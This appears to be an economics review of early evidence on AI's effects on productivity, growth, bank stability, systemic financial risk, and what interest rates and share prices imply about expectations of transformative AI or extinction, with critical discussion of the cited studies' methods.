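FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in this sector, which includes software companies, has grown much faster than usual since the arrival of generative AI, and much faster than in the whole economy. But Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output, so some of the gain may come from producing AI rather than using it.

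Estimates of AI adoption vary widely between surveys of firms. About 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). The figure was 69% in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, summarised in the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The surveys differ in countries, respondents and questions, and a yes-or-no answer shows little about how intensively a firm uses AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and describe adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains and expected more, but measured gains were smaller than perceived ones. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, not from lower costs.

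### Higher potential or an overheating economy?

US output has grown faster than the productivity evidence alone would suggest. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, business investment at 12.7%, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%.

Even AI's direct contribution to this growth is uncertain. Axios quotes Federal Reserve economists who point out that the national accounts have no separate category for AI and that much AI equipment is imported. If a company buys $1 billion of foreign chips, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, and GDP does not change.

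The economy can keep growing at this pace only if potential output, the most it can produce without pushing up inflation, grows as fast. Suppose potential output grew by 2% a year before AI and actual output now grows by 3.4%. If AI has also raised potential growth to 3.4%, the faster growth can continue. If potential growth is still 2%, after three years the economy will be producing about 4% more than it can sustain, and rising inflation or higher interest rates will eventually end the boom.

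Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), by Simone Lenzu of the New York Fed, argues that the data can look the same for years whether potential output is rising or the economy is overheating. Output, investment and share prices rise either way, and nobody observes potential output directly. A central bank that mistakes higher potential for overheating will suppress growth that could have lasted, while the opposite mistake will let inflation build.

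Inflation should help tell the cases apart, and some signs point to overheating. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1%, and that firms in some places cannot find construction workers because data centres have hired them. Home building shrank at a rate of 3.3%. Carollo and colleagues find that AI-related price rises have been large enough to raise overall inflation.

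However, prices can also rise while potential output is growing. Productivity can dip while firms reorganise around AI, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. During the dip, AI raises costs and inflation, even if it eventually lowers both. A year or two of high inflation would therefore not prove that demand alone drove the boom.

Lenzu adds that share prices can crash even when a forecast about productivity is correct. In the 1990s Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, judged correctly that information technology was raising potential output, but share prices still collapsed. This time more of the money is borrowed. In late 2025 the largest technology companies began to invest more than they earned from operations, and they raised over $100 billion in new debt. Insurers, pension funds and asset managers hold overlapping claims on the build-out, so a loss of confidence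 could cause each of them losses on several holdings at once. Lenzu's account is more worrying than that of Bivens, who saw little in the financing that would amplify a fall.

### Banks that use more AI

Banks are a good place to look for instability because they publish detailed accounts and their failures spread. *Artificial Intelligence and Risk-Taking in Banking* (Drăgan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies 35 listed Chinese banks between 2013 and 2024. Together they hold about 61% of the country's banking assets. The main sample has 227 bank-year observations, though another passage in the paper gives 241.

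To measure stability, they use the Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + equity/assets) / standard deviation of return on assets.

A bank's Z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its return on assets would have to fall to wipe out its equity. Return on assets is a year's profit divided by the bank's assets, and equity is what would be left for the owners after paying all debts. A bank with a return of 0.9%, equity equal to 7.1% of assets and a standard deviation of 0.05% has a Z-score of (0.9 + 7.1)/0.05, or 160.

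They measure AI intensity by counting keywords about AI agents, cloud computing and big data in each bank's annual report, putting the three counts on a common scale and averaging them. They then compare each bank with itself in other years, after removing changes that affected all banks. When a bank's AI intensity rises by one standard deviation, its Z-score is about 22% lower the next year. The score of the bank in the example would fall from 160 to 125. Profits are lower and more variable, while equity hardly changes. The link is stronger at banks that borrow heavily from other banks, and weaker at those with plenty of liquid assets, growing deposits or large provisions for bad loans.

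Banks might turn to AI because they are struggling, which would produce the same pattern. To deal with this, Drăgan and colleagues use four instruments, which are outside influences that change a bank's AI use but should affect its stability in no other way. One is the average AI intensity of the other banks in the same province. The others are local growth in the number of AI firms, in spending on new products relative to GDP, and in industrial research staff relative to population. Drăgan and colleagues predict each bank's AI intensity from these instruments and their control variables, and find that higher predicted intensity goes with lower stability.

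The instruments are open to doubt. A local technology boom can also change which companies borrow and how risky their loans are, and controls for income, industry and internet access may not capture this fully. Drăgan and colleagues also expected banks to copy their neighbours, but a bank used less AI when its neighbours used more. They suggest that banks compete for the same scarce staff or try to differ from one another. Either is possible, but an instrument is less convincing when its effect is the opposite of what was expected. Drăgan and colleagues do not claim to have fully established cause and effect.

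The timing of the Z-score is a more serious problem. The 2024 score combines profit and equity from 2024 with the standard deviation of profits from 2020–2023, and is then compared with AI intensity in 2023. Most of the variability therefore came before the AI use that is supposed to explain it. Banks build up AI gradually, so high intensity in 2023 may partly reflect high intensity in earlier years, but it is just as plausible that unsteady profits came first.

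The lowest score in the sample is about 36, so even the least stable bank was about 36 standard deviations from insolvency. A fall from 160 to 125 therefore means that profits have become less steady at a bank that is still far from failing. It doesn't provide a hazard rate for a growth model. Most of the years in the sample also predate ChatGPT, and cloud computing and big data account for much of the rise in the index, so the result is mainly about earlier technology.

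*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi 2026) studies generative AI at 809 American financial institutions between 2018 and 2025. An institution counts as an adopter once its regulatory filings mention generative AI. Kikuchi compares the change at adopters after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with the change at a weighted mix of other institutions, chosen to match the adopters' earlier path. Adoption lowers the yearly return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. The fall is 5.17 points at smaller institutions and 1.29 points at larger ones, although Kikuchi had predicted from his theory that it would be greater at larger ones.

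He blames the upfront cost of putting AI to work, as in the J-curve. If he is right, part of the instability could be temporary, and banks would recover once the spending paid off. But interest rates were also sharply higher in the months after ChatGPT's release, and several American regional banks failed. If those events hurt adopters and non-adopters differently, the estimated effect of AI would include that difference.

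Kikuchi's claim about systemic risk has much less support. He finds that a bank's profits rise when banks of similar size adopt AI, and infers that the banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled", so that one faulty model could hurt many banks at once. But the shared gains are not evidence that banks would also share losses, because banks may be learning from one another, which is also how he explains the gains. To test for the common failures that Nagaraj and Lee model, researchers would need to know which banks rely on the same AI systems and whether those banks lose money at the same time.

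Some evidence points the other way. Drăgan and colleagues cite a study by Rauf, who found that American banks using AI lent more to risky mortgage borrowers at higher rates, without more of the loans going bad. AI could make banks safer by helping them screen borrowers better, and its net effect may depend on how a bank uses it.

### Official assessments of systemic risk

Regulators have relied mostly on judgment. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, wrote the fullest assessment, for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. They start from five known sources of financial crises:

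- institutions that owe money on demand but hold assets they cannot sell quickly
- many institutions exposed to the same risk
- chains of obligations between institutions
- services with few alternative suppliers
- heavy borrowing

They then ask how eleven features of AI could make each source worse. Difficulty in monitoring AI ranks first, followed by dependence on a few providers and the use of similar models by many institutions. As an example of dependence on one provider, they cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024 (they date it to 2025). Excessive trust ranks next. If AI performs well in good times, people may take more risk and supervise it less, much as calm years lead people to rely more on AI in Meng's model.

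The committee's ranking is useful for deciding what to monitor, but it contains no probabilities or loss estimates. The committee calls the list speculative and incomplete. It also reports that the sudden market crashes caused by high-speed trading programs so far were brief and affected few institutions. Its proposals include higher capital and liquidity requirements, stronger rules for halting trading, and labels on financial products that use AI.

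Canadian securities regulators share the concern about concentration. According to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*, their 2025 report warns that heavy reliance on a few AI models could make markets more volatile and assets harder to sell. Like the European committee, they describe how a crisis could happen rather than an actual crisis.

### What interest rates reveal

Investors have money at stake, so market prices might reveal what they expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, study how to read such expectations from interest rates. In the standard theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is approximately

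r = ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is the discount rate, δ the yearly hazard of extinction, γ the risk aversion coefficient and g the growth rate of consumption. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less and borrow more. People who expect to die also see little point in saving. Both push interest rates up.

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and expected growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if everyone expects growth of 10%, or if they expect growth of 2% and an extinction hazard of 8% a year. A high interest rate by itself therefore cannot show whether investors expect faster growth or extinction.

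A low real interest rate seems more informative than a high one, since it suggests that investors expect neither rapid growth nor extinction from AI. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

Low long-term interest rates are stronger evidence against confident expectations of rapid growth or extinction than against moderate ones. If investors see a 10% chance that growth will be 10% a year for the next 30 years, and otherwise expect 2%, the 30-year rate rises by only about 0.3 percentage points. People would be poorer in the 2% case and value the money far more, so the price they pay today for a promise of money in 30 years depends mostly on that case. A 10% chance of the 8% annual extinction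 hazard raises the rate by about the same amount, and even a 50% chance of either adds only about two points. Long-term rates could therefore be low even if investors saw a risk of extinction that most people would find alarming.

The link between growth and interest rates is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings new medicines that money can't buy today, a dollar may be worth more to people later than now, and they might save more even though they expect to be rich. Rates could also rise without any change in expected growth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) considers one possible cause, a race to accumulate wealth before the breakthrough.

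Baker reports that the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. He says most commentators attribute most of the rise to AI spending, which adds to the demand for borrowed funds. He is not sure, and says investors may instead now expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. The bond rate also includes expected inflation, which the formula leaves out. Either explanation could hold without investors expecting explosive growth or extinction.

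### What share prices reveal

High prices for AI shares could reflect fear as well as optimism, as Chen (2026) shows in *Hedging the Singularity*. (This is Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board, not the Chen who wrote about Ghost GDP.) His model includes a small chance each year of a sudden jump in AI's abilities that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share going to ordinary households. Their consumption falls by 25%, because most of the gains go to owners of private AI companies whose shares the public cannot buy.

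Listed AI companies also gain from the jump. Their dividends more than triple, while those of other companies rise by a fifth. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to households after the jump as before it. Investors therefore buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods, and pay more for each dollar of dividends:

| Yearly chance of the jump | Chance that the jump causes extinction | Price per dollar of dividends, AI shares | Price per dollar of dividends, other shares |
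|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | 0% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 0.8% | 0% | $21.20 | $12.30 |
| 1.0% | 0% | $26.50 | $13.30 |
| 1.0% | 20% | $20.50 | $12.00 |

Extinction risk lowers the price of AI shares, because the insurance they provide is useless if nobody survives to collect. The same risk raises interest rates, but investors' fears can't be inferred from share prices and interest rates alone, because share prices depend almost entirely on the yearly chance of a jump that people survive. That chance is 0.8% if a jump has a 1% chance of happening and causes extinction one time in five, and also if it has a 0.8% chance and never causes extinction. Share prices are therefore almost the same in both cases, and telling them apart would require knowing the chance of a jump from some other source.

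Chen's numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not test it. He compares them with the rise of the technology-heavy NASDAQ index, but higher profits could explain much of that rise. AI agents generated nearly all of the paper from his outline. Chen acknowledges that one result, about when households would block AI development, is correct as written only if extinction risk is left out. His share-price result does not depend on the flawed one.

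Insurance is thus a third possible explanation for high share prices, besides Wachter and Wachter's productivity booms and Caballero's excessive optimism.

### The limits of a short record

A few years of data could reveal an explosion in growth but not a modest change. American growth in output per person has typically varied by about 2.6 percentage points from year to year, by Ramey and Ramey's measure. If each year's variation is independent, distinguishing average growth of 2.5% from 2% with reasonable confidence would take about 108 years of data. A jump to 10% would stand out almost immediately. No such jump has occurred, so explosive growth has not begun, but we can't infer from this whether it will.

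Low use of AI makes its effects harder to detect. Meng and Chen calculate that the margin of error in one comparison of employment across occupations would have to shrink by 51–64% to rule out that employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts. That would normally take four to eight times as much data. More time would help, and so would heavier use of AI, which would make the effects larger.

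A few years without a crisis are equally weak evidence about the risk of rare crises. If AI caused a serious setback on average once every five years, the chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's release would still be 45%. At the usual 95% confidence level, four years without a setback rule out only a hazard above about 75% a year. Ruling out a hazard of 2% a year would take about 150 years without a setback, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

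Waiting longer would not settle how large the risk of extinction is. Imagine 1,000 planets with an extinction hazard of 1% a year and another 1,000 with none. After 50 years, about 607 of the dangerous planets still have people on them, and their historical records show no extinctions, just like those on the safe planets. An outside observer who picked a planet at random and found it inhabited would lower the probability that it was dangerous from 50% to 38%. People disagree about whether the inhabitants can reason in the same way, since they could not have observed anything else. Even if they can, they would still have a 38% chance of living on a dangerous planet. They would learn more from near misses and from tests of the technology itself than from their own survival.
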